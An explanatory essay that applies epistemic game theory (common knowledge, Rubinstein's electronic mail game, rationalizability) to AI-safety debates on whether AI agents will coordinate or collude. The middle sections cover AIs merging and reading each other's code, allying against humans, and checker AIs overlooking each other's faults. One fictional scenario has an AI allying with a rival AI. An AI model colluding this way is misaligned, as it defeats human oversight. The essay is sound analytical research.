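# How far game-theoretic predictions about coordinating AI agents can be trusted

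## What does game theory assume agents believe about one another?

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions in which each participant's outcome also depends on what the others choose. Economists apply it to firms, bidders and governments, and AI safety researchers use it to predict whether AI agents (software systems that pursue goals with little supervision) will work together when they have the same task, cover for another agent whose work they check, or keep their commitments. Each of these predictions depends on what the agents believe about one another, and game theory's standard assumptions about those beliefs are strong.

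The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) describes a game in its simplest form as a set of players, the actions open to each player, and a payoff for each player from every combination of actions. The players choose without seeing one another's choices. A player is rational if it picks the action with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs, and such an action is called a best response to those beliefs. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's action is a best response to what the others actually do, so no player can gain by changing its action alone.

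### Two games

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players (call them Ann and Bob) each cooperate or defect. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Ann defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Bob defects, she gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 either way, and the same holds for Bob, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. Ann needs to know only her own payoffs to see that defecting is better for her, and she can be entirely wrong about Bob's.

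The argument assumes that Ann treats Bob's choice as independent of hers. If she instead expects him to match whatever she does, cooperating looks better, because it brings her 2 and defecting brings her 0. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, treats this exception as important because AI agents may often face others that run on the same underlying model.

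The second example is a joint project. Conditions for the project are good with probability 0.2. Joining pays 1 if conditions are good and both players join, and it costs c otherwise. Staying out pays 0. When conditions are bad, joining loses c whatever the other player does. When they are good, the payoffs are these:

| Good conditions | Bob joins | Bob stays out |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann joins** | 1, 1 | −c, 0 |
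| **Ann stays out** | 0, −c | 0, 0 |

*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) presents the same game as a story about two generals, each of whom wants to attack only if the enemy is unprepared and the other general attacks too.

Suppose first that both players are certain that conditions are good, and that each is certain the other is certain. Both joining is then an equilibrium, because a player who drops out gets 0 instead of 1. Both staying out is also an equilibrium, because a player who joins alone loses c. Ann's better choice depends on the probability q she assigns to Bob joining. Joining earns her q − (1 − q)c on average, which is at least 0 exactly when q is at least c/(1 + c). This threshold is 2/3 when c = 2 and 1/3 when c = 0.5.

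A player who has heard nothing about conditions should stay out in both cases. Even if the other were certain to join, joining would earn 0.2 − 0.8c on average, which is −1.4 for c = 2 and −0.2 for c = 0.5. Players therefore need some news about conditions before joining, and then it matters who has heard the news and who knows that the other has heard it.

### Knowledge about knowledge

Ann's decision depends on what she expects Bob to do. Bob's decision also depends on what he expects Ann to do, so she has to consider what he expects of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates this regress with the economist Thomas Schelling's example of a couple who lose each other in a department store. Robert should go to the second floor only if he is confident enough that Liz will go there. He can be confident of that only if he thinks she is confident that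 he will go there, which requires her to think that he is confident that she will, and so on. A higher-order belief is a belief about another agent's beliefs, or about its beliefs about beliefs, to any depth.

A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If each student in a class has heard privately that the instructor will be late, the delay is mutual knowledge, though each student may think that nobody else has heard. If one of them then says so in front of the whole class, the delay becomes common knowledge.

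The additional levels can change behaviour even when nobody learns a new fact about the world. In one example, two diners in a group have barbecue sauce on their faces, and nobody can see their own face. The cook announces that at least one face is messy and that he will ring a bell repeatedly until every messy diner has wiped. Everyone already knows that there is a messy face, since everyone can see at least one of the two. Nobody wipes at the first ring. Each messy diner can then reason that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce, concluded from the announcement that his own face was messy, and wiped it. Both therefore wipe their faces at the second ring. This reasoning depends on the announcement, because without it a diner who saw no sauce would have had no reason to wipe.

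David Lewis gave the first full philosophical analysis of common knowledge in 1969, and the mathematician Robert Aumann defined it formally in 1976. If K(E) is the event that everyone knows E, then E is common knowledge when E, K(E), K(K(E)) and every further step hold. In much of this literature, "knowing" a fact means giving it probability 1. A weaker notion, common p-belief, requires only a probability of at least p at each step.

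### Types, priors and information

In 1967, the economist John Harsanyi found a compact way to write down an endless hierarchy of beliefs about beliefs. He gave each player a type, which is a full description of that player's private information, including its beliefs about the other players' types. Each of Bob's possible types has beliefs about Ann's type, so a belief about Bob's type is also a belief about his beliefs, and the whole hierarchy can be derived from a short table of types and their beliefs. Models that use Harsanyi's method usually assume a common prior, a single probability distribution over states of the world and types from which every player starts. Each player then updates on its own type, so two players' beliefs differ only if they have learned different things. The information structure is the rule that determines which signals each player receives about the world and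 about the others' signals.

Here is a small one for the joint project. Ann observes the conditions. If they are good, her computer sends Bob a message, which goes missing one time in ten. Bob cannot reply. The common prior then has three entries:

| State | Probability |
|---|---|
| Conditions good, message arrives | 0.18 |
| Conditions good, message lost | 0.02 |
| Conditions bad, no message | 0.80 |

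Ann has two types, one for good conditions and one for bad, and Bob has two, one with a message and one without. Without a message, Bob gives good conditions a probability of 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4 percent. With a message, he is certain that conditions are good and that Ann knows it. When conditions are good, Ann gives probability 0.9 to Bob having the message and 0.1 to him not having it and therefore thinking good conditions very unlikely. So when the message arrives, good conditions are mutual knowledge but not common knowledge, because Ann does not know that Bob knows. If the two computers had gone on to confirm each message and each confirmation, as in the economist Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, the players would have had a different and much longer hierarchy of beliefs about the same fact.

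Harsanyi's method still assumes common knowledge. As Rubinstein (1992) describes it in *The electronic mail game*, each player knows its own type, and the prior distribution of types is common knowledge. Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir showed in 1985 that, under quite general conditions, there is always a set of types large enough to represent whatever the players believe about one another. But an analyst who writes down a small table, like the one above, assumes that the players hold no beliefs outside it and that this is common knowledge among them. That may be a fair approximation for two agents that one developer trained together, but it is a much stronger assumption for agents from rival companies that have never met.

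### Payoffs, rationality and strategies

The phrase "common knowledge of the game" can conflate three separate assumptions: that the players have common knowledge of the payoffs, of the players' rationality, and of the strategy each player will follow. Any one of these assumptions can be false while the other two are true.

The most familiar kind of uncertainty is about payoffs. In the joint project, Ann may be unsure whether conditions are good, or whether Bob's cost is 0.5 or 2. She may also know both but be unsure whether Bob knows that she does.

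Common knowledge of rationality often rules out fewer actions than one might expect. An action is rationalizable if it survives repeated removal of actions that are never a best response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game in which Ann chooses among x, y and z, and Bob among l, c and r. Bob gets less from r than from l whatever Ann does, so a rational Bob never chooses r. Ann gets 4 from z if Bob chooses r and nothing otherwise, so once she is certain that Bob is rational, she won't choose z either. Each round of removal requires one more level of belief in rationality. With two players, the actions consistent with common belief in rationality are exactly those that survive every round.

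In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only defection survives the procedure. In the joint project, when it is common knowledge that conditions are good, the procedure removes nothing, because each player's best response is to do what the other does. Ann may therefore join because she expects Bob to join, while Bob stays out because he expects her to stay out. The project then fails even though both are rational, each is certain that the other is rational, each is certain that the other is certain of this, and so on.

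The missing assumption is that players know one another's strategies. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) works out how much of this knowledge an equilibrium requires. If each player is rational, knows its own payoffs and knows what the others will do, then each choice is optimal against the others' actual choices, which makes the choices a Nash equilibrium without any need for common knowledge. In the paper's example, both players get 2 if they match on one action, 1 if they match on the other, and nothing if they mismatch. In one state of the model, both choose the inferior action, and each is certain of what the other will do. They are in equilibrium even though one of them assigns probability 1/2 to the other being irrational, so they lack even mutual knowledge of rationality.

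Players are usually less sure of each other than that. Aumann and Brandenburger proved that two players' probabilistic forecasts of each other's actions form a Nash equilibrium if the payoffs, the players' rationality and the forecasts themselves are all mutual knowledge. Their actions can still clash even when the forecasts are in equilibrium. In the joint project with c = 2, if each player expects the other to join with probability 2/3, both are indifferent between joining and staying out, so Ann may join while Bob stays out.

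With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger also require a common prior and common knowledge of the forecasts. They show by example that no finite number of levels of mutual knowledge of the forecasts is enough. Two players in effect toss coins against each other, while a third, Matt, chooses between a safe 2 and a bet that pays 3 if the coins match. In equilibrium the coins match half the time and Matt takes the safe option. But Aumann and Brandenburger construct beliefs, with a common prior and common knowledge of everyone's rationality, under which Matt assigns probability 3/4 to a match and takes the bet. Everyone knows everyone's forecasts in this construction, and it can be extended to any finite number of levels of mutual knowledge.

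Both men had earlier written that the game itself must be common knowledge, and in this paper they withdrew that view. This makes equilibrium predictions less demanding in one respect, but leaves the harder question of how players who choose simultaneously would know each other's strategies. The usual answers are history, convention and culture. Two AI agents might have shared training data, a communication channel, or access to each other's code, and how well any of these provides that knowledge has to be checked case by case.

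### Three predictions about AI agents

Three predictions in safety arguments depend on beliefs of this kind. The first is that AI agents will coordinate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that coordination failures between agents with the same objective will become less of a problem as the agents get better at communicating and reasoning about others. One agent can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, since none of them has a reason to lie or deviate. This assumes that the announcement arrives, that every agent interprets it the same way, and that the agents know they share an objective. The survey also describes an experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5, now an old model. One was trained further on the American convention of pulling right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on an Indian convention of pulling left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations,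 compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training. The experimenters deliberately created the conflict, so the failure rate can't be applied to deployed systems, but the experiment is a clear example of agents that share a goal but don't know each other's strategies.

The second prediction is that agents will collude, coordinating for their own benefit in a way that defeats the purpose others had in setting up the interaction. Several AI safety proposals have one system check or attack another, and they work only if the two do not cooperate. An agent that deliberately overlooks a fault in another's work usually takes a risk that makes sense only if it expects the other to cooperate. People who predict collusion tend to assume that agents have this expectation, often reasoning that the agents are similar or can signal to each other in secret. Pricing algorithms that learn by trial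 and error may reach the same result without any such expectation.

The third is that agents will make commitments and honour them. The survey calls a commitment credible when other actors believe that the agent will follow through. Suppose that Ann, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, installs a device that makes her cooperate exactly when Bob does. If Bob defects, he gets 0 whether or not the device is genuine. If he cooperates, he gets 2 if the device is genuine and −1 if it is a sham and Ann defects regardless. He should cooperate only if he thinks there is at least a 1/3 chance that the device is genuine. The usual prediction assumes that Bob has seen the commitment and believes it, and that Ann expected him to when she decided whether to bind herself.

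## Why do some researchers expect AI systems to coordinate more easily than humans?

People who predict that AI agents will coordinate, collude or honour commitments often rely on the more general claim that AI systems will be better at working together than people. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, made this claim in a 2019 post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. Dai thought AIs would probably coordinate more easily and on a larger scale than humans can, for example by merging. Two AIs merge, in Dai's sense, when they combine their utility functions and become a single agent that pursues the combination. A utility function gives each outcome a number according to how much an agent wants it.

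Dai argued that AIs able to merge would not need laws among themselves, so trying to carry today's legal institutions into the AI era would probably be futile. He was replying to the economist Robin Hanson, who had compared humans in an age of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson argued that humans could live comfortably among robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protect humans.

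This matters for safety research because corrigible AIs, which let people shut them down or change how they work, seemingly could not merge with AIs that are not corrigible or are corrigible in a different way. If merging is a large competitive advantage, corrigible AIs will become less competitive than other AIs. Dai concluded that any safety method meant to keep an AI competitive also has to preserve its ability to coordinate with other AIs.

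Recent writing still makes this claim. Dai's *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) lists the risk that high coordination ability will concentrate resources and power once AI surpasses humans. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, an American AI lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it so that it can ally with a Chinese AI. To make sure neither defects, the two combine hundreds of thousands of instances of both into a joint entity, which the scenario compares to a corporate merger. A reader's comment on the scenario describes a purpose-built AI that enforces a treaty limiting one rival to 25 percent of the resources in space and the other to 50 percent. These scenarios show what their writers expect, but they aren't evidence that AIs could make such agreements work.

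### Merging, or building a successor

Dai (2008) argued in *trade or merge?* that merging might suit AIs better than companies. Two companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each lacks information the other has. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates a permanent one, because managers and staff don't fully share the owners' interests. AIs could avoid that problem by building a third AI with exactly the goals they have agreed on, checking those goals during construction, and then transferring all their information and assets to it. Dai expected checking a new AI this way to be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running, and suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

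Minds that cannot merge might instead rewrite themselves to share one goal, while a trusted third party checks that each has done so. Dai pointed out that this process could stop when only two groups were left, since no third party would remain to check them.

Merging is attractive mainly because it enforces the agreement. In the discussion of the 2019 post, one reader suggested that wars happen only when the two sides lack common knowledge of who would win, since otherwise they would agree on the result and skip the fighting. Dai replied with an example in which two countries both know that A would conquer B with probability 0.9 and that war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if B wins the roll and nobody can enforce the result, A can attack anyway. Rolling would therefore raise B's chance of being conquered from 0.9 to 0.9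 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, so B should refuse. Common knowledge of the odds doesn't prevent the war in this case, because B cannot rely on A's promise.

The AIs would still have to bargain over how much weight each utility function gets. Suppose each unit of resources produces 10 units of value by A's standards or 1 by B's. If each function gets a weight of 0.5, the merged agent counts 5 for every unit it spends on A's goal and 0.5 for every unit it spends on B's, so it spends everything on A's. B should therefore reject equal weights, but only if B knows how easily A's goal can be satisfied. One critic of Dai's proposal added that chance events could later make one goal easier to pursue than the other, so weights chosen in advance would turn out badly. The critic came to think that AIs might find weights acceptable to both if they had identical prior beliefs and unlimited time to reason, which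 are strong conditions.

Jonathan Paulson objected in 2023 that AIs increasingly looked unlikely to have explicit utility functions, and that without them, saying AIs could merge their utility functions is not much better than saying humans could. Dai replied that AIs that improve themselves will probably end up with some stable, explicit representation of their values, because it protects them against manipulation and gradual change and makes coordination easier. Dai added that even without one, AIs could negotiate and jointly build a successor with compromise values, much as parents raise a child but more easily and reliably.

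Both answers concern future systems. The second requires the AIs to verify that a newly built mind has the values they agreed on, which human researchers still can't do reliably. Each AI must also believe that the other has represented its values honestly and will hand over everything it controls. People who discussed the details on the forum LessWrong, where much of this debate took place, acknowledged that they were assuming the necessary technology would exist.

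### Reading each other's code

An AI could in principle show another AI its source code and complete memory, which no human can do. The other AI could then predict the first AI's behavior by analyzing the code or running a copy in a simulation. Game theorists have shown that cooperation can be a stable outcome, called a program equilibrium, when each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. This applies to real AIs only if the code shown is the code that runs and the other AI can understand it.

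Paulson doubted the second requirement. Today's AIs are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and Paulson compared reading them to humans coordinating by looking at one another's brain scans. Running a copy to see what it does is also difficult, because the copy may notice that it is in a test. By contrast, a reader commenting on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* said that far more advanced AIs that met could easily examine each other's internal workings and learn everything about each other's goals and prior commitments.

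Even if the technology improves that much, the owners may not allow it. Another forum participant pointed out that companies will certainly examine their own AIs closely, but that it is unclear why AIs with different owners would be transparent to each other. An AI can also choose which code to reveal, and may show whatever will make its partner do what it wants. One proposed remedy is for each AI to rebuild itself from scratch while the other watches. This is close to jointly building a successor and has the same weakness, because the AI that is watching cannot tell from the reconstruction whether the original has left a copy running elsewhere.

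### Copies and similar training

A company can run one AI model as millions of copies and update them all at once, so some researchers think it makes more sense to treat those copies as one agent than to treat a nation as one. In the exchange with Paulson, a commenter imagined billions of uploaded copies of the mathematician John von Neumann deciding it would be better if they were in charge. The reply was that the copies would not decide anything collectively. Most, according to the reply, would work for whichever group of humans had created them or worked with them most closely, since cooperating is not trivial even with a near-copy of oneself.

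Being a copy helps most when both copies face the same situation. In the joint-project game, suppose Ann and Bob are identical programs. Ann can predict what Bob would do with her message about conditions by asking what she would do in his place, but she still can't tell whether the message has reached him. Copies that work for different users will have many such gaps in what they know about each other, and they may have conflicting instructions.

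Separately built AIs might have similar aims because developers train them in similar ways. Paulson answered that this is even more true of humans, who often fail to coordinate. Another critic expected AIs to vary more than people do in their goals and ways of thinking, which would make it harder for them to predict one another. Similar aims can also cause conflict. Two AIs that each want to control as many computers as possible have reason to distrust each other if they know they share this aim. Similar training will lead agents to coordinate only if their aims are compatible and each agent knows that they are.

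### Decision theories that favour similar reasoners

On the standard account, a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma should defect because their choice does not affect the other player's. Some researchers defend logical decision theories, on which an agent should choose as if it were deciding for every agent that reasons in the same way. Thane Ruthenis set out the resulting argument about AIs in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023). It holds that one action best serves a given goal in a given situation, so AIs that get better at reasoning will converge on similar methods. Each can then predict the others by examining its own reasoning, which lets them strike a deal without communicating. Humans are left out because they and the AIs can't predict each other. Ruthenis compared this to two criminals who know each other so well that they invent the same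 alibi in separate rooms, while a third, whom neither knows, tells a different story.

The reasoners may not have to be identical for cooperation to make sense. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, let p be the probability that Bob's choice matches Ann's, whichever choice she makes. If Ann cooperates, she gets 2 if they match and −1 if they don't, an average of 3p − 1. If she defects, she gets 0 if they match and 3 if they don't, an average of 3 − 3p. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when p is 2/3 or more. A defender of the standard account would reject this calculation and still tell Ann to defect.

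The prediction therefore requires both agents to accept this kind of reasoning and each to be fairly confident that the other does. Ruthenis considered whether an AI might pretend to reason this way and then betray the others. Ruthenis answered that if pretending were the better method, every AI would discover it and none could cooperate, so sincere cooperation must be better. This argument assumes that the AIs have already converged on the same method. While only some have, a sincere cooperator can lose to a pretender.

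### Greater intelligence

The broadest argument is that sufficiently intelligent AIs will see that coordination gets them more of what they want, and will be clever enough to overcome any obstacle by one mechanism or another. In one version, human societies coordinate badly because people differ so much in ability. For example, public policy is worse because most people don't understand economics. AIs could all be as capable as the best human researchers, which would make it easier for them to find good arrangements.

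Dai gave a related argument after Hanson called the idea of vastly superior AI coordination implausible on its face and noted that even agents with perfectly matching values may coordinate poorly. This puzzled Dai, because most of the difficulty of coordinating in the real world seemed to come from differences in values. Dai also argued that designers will explore a much wider range of possible minds than evolution has, that some of those minds will coordinate far better than humans, and that competition will favour them.

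Another participant agreed with Hanson that matching values are not enough, and said that agents generally also need common knowledge that their values match and that they are willing to cooperate. This participant doubted that competition would select for cooperation, since natural selection often rewards organisms that benefit from cooperation without cooperating themselves. Dai answered that the relevant kind of cooperation comes with a mechanism that makes it reciprocal, so the argument again depends on specific mechanisms. Intelligence also helps an agent deceive, and it is unclear whether the ability to detect deception will grow faster than the ability to deceive. Intelligence alone doesn't let Ann predict whether Bob will join the project when joining and staying out are both equilibria.

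Each route depends on a different belief about the other agent:

| Route | What each agent must believe about the other | How the belief could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Merging or building a successor | It has represented its values honestly and will hand over everything it controls | It keeps hidden resources or copies |
| Reading code | It really runs the code it shows, and can read mine | Its code is unreadable, or its owner conceals part of it |
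| Being copies | It has the same goals and knows roughly what I know | It has other instructions or missed a message |
| Similar training | Its aims are compatible with mine | It wants the same scarce resources for itself |
| Decision theory | Its choice will match mine, and it expects the same of me | It is equally capable but reasons differently |
| Greater intelligence | It sees the same gains and expects the same solution | It expects a different solution, or is deceiving me |

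### How good would AI coordination have to be?

AIs may also have disadvantages that humans don't. A program that can copy itself anywhere in the world might break an agreement and disappear, or return under another name, while a person has only one body and can't easily hide from the government. Dai responded to this objection with the argument about the wide range of possible minds. That argument gives a reason to think that trustworthy AIs could exist, but a potential partner would still have to tell them apart from untrustworthy ones that have copies in reserve.

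Matthew Barnett, a researcher who studies AI's economic effects, accepts that some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than humans. But he expects this ability to grow gradually and vary among AIs, and he doesn't think it follows automatically from intelligence. He thinks humans will probably hand over control while AIs are only modestly better at coordinating than they are, so humans need not prepare for a perfectly united coalition. They would also see AI power becoming more concentrated and could respond. Law and trade often serve agents with different values and unequal power better than war does, and Barnett thinks a group that coordinates better internally would not necessarily bring down the legal system.

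Barnett's critics replied that gradual growth doesn't prevent advanced AIs from eventually acting as a single agent. Behaviour in a coordination game can also change abruptly. If Ann's confidence that Bob will join the project rises slowly from 60 to 70 percent, her behaviour changes when it passes the 2/3 threshold for c = 2. Observers who track only what the agents do may get little warning, even if the underlying ability improves smoothly.

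Ruthenis thinks the exotic mechanisms are plausible but unnecessary. Powerful groups that hate each other, such as rival colonial empires, have often joined forces to exploit weaker ones, and *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* attributes this to faster communication among the powerful. A tribal leader who tries to play two industrial nations off against each other meets each of them occasionally, while the nations meet constantly and understand each other's hints. They also have treaties and trade at stake, not just this one territory. They soon discover the scheme, and each can offer the other more than the tribe can.

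A commenter objected that this misdescribes colonial history. The colonial powers fought each other repeatedly, and native peoples joined one side or another with very different results: the Cherokee fared much better than the Pequot. The commenter also expected AIs that partly share human values to side with humans, as the democracies sided with one another in the Second World War. Ruthenis asked how often the colonized had ended up better off by playing both sides. Neither counted cases, so their exchange doesn't show how often rivals combine. Another commenter doubted that AIs would get much chance to negotiate, because software services commonly answer one request without knowing who sent it and then lose all memory of it.

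Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, points out that the Spanish conquistadors conquered much of the Americas while fighting one another, and infers that AIs might not need to coordinate much to take over the world. Paulson agreed that humans could lose power to AIs that coordinate poorly. Evidence that AIs coordinate no better than humans would therefore weaken arguments that rely on superior coordination, but it would not rule out an AI takeover.

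### May researchers assume that superintelligent systems will collude?

*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes a hope held at the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, that many different AIs could check and balance one another like the branches of the US government. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, rejected that hope in a 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe. In a passage quoted in *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait on AI Risk*, he imagined 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity. He wrote that the obvious equilibrium is for the 20 to cooperate with each other but not with humans, who cannot reason reliably about the AIs' code.

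The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for early work on nanotechnology, challenged this assumption later that year. Drexler disputed only the claim that superintelligent systems will always collude, which a single workable exception would refute. Drexler listed circumstances that make collusion easier: few participants, success even if some refuse to take part, similar histories and goals, free communication, repeated decisions that others can observe, and common knowledge of all of these. Reversing these circumstances makes collusion harder. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, had written in 2015 that the case for inevitable collusion rested on many implicit assumptions, and seven years later Drexler had still not seen anyone state them.

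Yudkowsky replied that if 20 entities much smarter than you can all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to imagine you can get them to defect. Drexler, in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, answered that dismissing promising approaches "calls for something like a theorem", not an appeal to generic smart entities. Yudkowsky did not expect a formal proof and granted that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would contain a defector. The harder question was which systems people could build with current training methods. Yudkowsky could believe that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but doubted they would be useful enough to protect the world from stronger ones a few months later. Drexler thought they could be useful enough, and objected to treating every highly capable system as a mind with its own goals.

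Their disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. Adam Jermyn, an AI researcher who joined the discussion, thought that showing collusion is avoidable in some cases was an unhelpful standard, because researchers have to choose between approaches and need to know which is more likely to work. He considered collusion between copies reasonably likely and knew of no way to prevent it. Drexler replied that copies always match in the trivial sense that they give identical answers to identical inputs, and that whether they also support each other's deceptions when their inputs differ depends on how people use them.

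Other participants argued about whether the AIs would gain anything from cooperating. One held that agents who want to rebuild the universe in different ways are in pure conflict, since any resources one gets are lost to the other. Another replied that this ignores the humans, who might switch both AIs off. If each AI values controlling the universe at 1 and being switched off at 0, then removing the humans and tossing a coin for control is worth 0.5 to each of them. The first participant answered that such an alliance would last only until one member could overpower the other. An AI that foresees this has less reason to join, for the same reason country B should refuse to roll the die.

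Yudkowsky sketched how the 20 AIs might cooperate. Each could simulate a range of possible AIs and cooperate if it expects enough cooperation from them. This rule requires only a probability, so the AIs would not need common knowledge of one another's goals. But if all 20 follow the rule, each one's choice depends on how much cooperation it thinks the others expect. If they all expect a great deal, they all cooperate, and if they all expect very little, they all defect, so either expectation turns out to be correct.

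## How can a small doubt about others' knowledge destroy coordination?

In Rubinstein's 1989 electronic mail game, two rational players with a nearly perfect communication link fail to coordinate, however many messages get through. The argument is easiest to follow in the joint project with c = 2, where a player should join only if the other is at least 2/3 likely to join.

As in the earlier one-message example, conditions are good with probability 0.2, only Ann observes them, and her computer messages Bob if they are good. In this version, Bob's computer automatically confirms the message, Ann's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message goes missing with probability 0.01, and the exchange stops at the first loss. Ann and Bob then each see how many messages their own computer sent and decide whether to join.

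| What happened | Sent by Ann's computer | Sent by Bob's computer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions bad | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Good, Ann's first message lost | 1 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Good, Bob's first confirmation lost | 1 | 1 | 0.00198 |
| Good, Ann's second message lost | 2 | 1 | 0.00196 |
| Good, Bob's second confirmation lost | 2 | 2 | 0.00194 |

The table continues without end, and each row is 0.99 times as likely as the one before. Each message that arrives adds one level of mutual knowledge. After one message, both players know that conditions are good; after two, both know that they both know this. When conditions are good, an average of 99 messages arrive before one is lost.

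### The argument, step by step

If Bob has received nothing, either conditions are bad, or they are good and Ann's first message was lost. The probability that they are good is 0.002/0.802, or about 0.0025. Even if Ann were certain to join, Bob would lose 1.99 on average by joining, so he stays out.

Suppose Ann sees good conditions but receives no confirmation. Either her message was lost, with probability 0.002, or Bob's confirmation was, with probability 0.00198. The chance that Bob received nothing is therefore 0.002/0.00398, which equals 1/(2 − 0.01), or about 0.503. Ann can work out that he stays out in that case, so the chance that he joins is at most 0.497, well short of the 2/3 she needs. Joining would lose her at least 0.51 on average, so she stays out too.

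Ann is very unsure whether her message arrived, even though messages arrive 99 times in 100, because she received no confirmation. Either her message or the confirmation was lost. Her message is slightly more likely to be the lost one, because Bob's computer sends a confirmation only if her message arrives.

Suppose Bob has received one message and nothing after it. He knows that conditions are good and that Ann knows it. Either his confirmation was lost, in which case Ann is in the position just described and stays out, or Ann received it and her second message was lost. The first possibility again has probability 0.503, so Bob stays out. Ann faces the same odds about Bob if she has received one confirmation, and so on, so staying out is the only rationalizable action for any number of messages. The project never happens, even if a hundred messages arrive, although joining would be an equilibrium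 if good conditions were common knowledge.

A more reliable network doesn't change the result unless its loss rate is exactly zero. If only one message in a million went missing, Ann would still think it very slightly more likely than not that Bob had received nothing. The penalty for joining alone matters more. With c = 0.5, the threshold is 1/3, and the argument stops at Ann's first decision.

The players would do well if they could bind themselves in advance to a plan in which Ann joins whenever conditions are good and Bob joins if he has received at least one message. The project would then succeed in 99 percent of the cases where conditions are good, and Ann would earn 0.194 on average. But if the plan isn't binding, Ann would rather stay out when no confirmation arrives. Bob foresees this and wants a second message, which gives Ann a reason to want a second confirmation. As Morris and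 Shin point out, the agreement fails because each player decides after the messages have stopped and cares only about its own loss. Two programs that just follow one developer's instructions would carry it out.

Doubt about timing can have the same effect. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, every message arrives, either instantly or after a short delay, say one second, with equal probability. The players have no shared clock, and they gain or lose for every second they spend on the project. Ann learns that conditions are good and immediately tells Bob. If he plans to start y seconds after hearing from her, then y seconds after sending the message she thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that he has started. With c = 2, she would lose 0.5 on average by working through the next second, so she waits until y + 1 seconds after sending. If Ann plans to start x seconds after sending,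 the same reasoning leads Bob to wait x seconds after he hears. These plans require both x = y + 1 and y = x, which is impossible, so neither player ever starts.

### The general theorem

The same sensitivity arises generally, not only in Rubinstein's unusual network. In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) proved that whenever a type has several rationalizable actions, tiny changes in its beliefs can make any one of them the only rationalizable action.

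To state this exactly, let S(t) be the set of rationalizable actions for a type t that belongs to a model with finitely many types. For every action a in S(t), there is a sequence of types t₁, t₂, t₃, … such that

S(tₘ) = {a} for every m, and tₘ → t.

The arrow means that, for each order k, the kth-order beliefs of tₘ converge to those of t as m increases. First-order beliefs are about conditions, second-order beliefs are also about the other player's first-order beliefs, and so on. A type therefore counts as close to t if its beliefs nearly match t's up to some high order, even if they differ completely above that order. Weinstein and Yildiz chose this standard because they had in mind an analyst who can check only finitely many orders of belief, and those imprecisely. Behaviour no longer jumps if types count as close only when their beliefs are close at all orders at once.

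The theorem also needs a richness condition. For each action of each player, the model must allow some payoffs under which that action is strictly best whatever the others do. In symbols, for each player i and action aᵢ there must be a state θ such that

uᵢ(θ, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) > uᵢ(θ, a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)

for every other action a′ᵢ and every combination a₋ᵢ of the other players' actions. The joint project meets only half of this condition. Staying out is strictly best when conditions are bad, but joining is never best regardless of what the other player does. To satisfy the condition, add a third possibility, ideal conditions, in which joining pays 1 even for a player who joins alone.

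The idea behind the proof is to build a chain of imagined players. The first is a Bob who is certain that conditions are ideal, so he joins. The next is an Ann who is certain that conditions are merely good and that she is dealing with that Bob. She expects him to join, so joining is her only sensible action. A second Bob, certain that conditions are good and that he is dealing with that Ann, joins as well. He believes that conditions are good and that Ann believes it, so his beliefs match common knowledge of good conditions for two levels. They differ only at the third level, where he thinks that Ann thinks that Bob thinks conditions are ideal. After a thousand steps, the beliefs match for a thousand levels, and joining is still the only rationalizable action. If the chain starts instead with a Bob who is certain that conditions are bad, staying out is the only rationalizable action.

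This chain works even if nobody in it ever meets the first Bob and conditions are never ideal, as long as the players lack common knowledge that ideal conditions are impossible. If they had that common knowledge, staying out would always be a best response to a player who stays out, so it would be rationalizable for every type. Doubts about beliefs could then rule out joining but never staying out, which is why the original version of the joint project appears to show only that doubt prevents coordination. Whether richness is a reasonable assumption for AI agents depends on what designs they consider possible. A developer could train a model to report every fault it finds, or to help its partner whatever happens, and either model would have an action that is best regardless of what others do.

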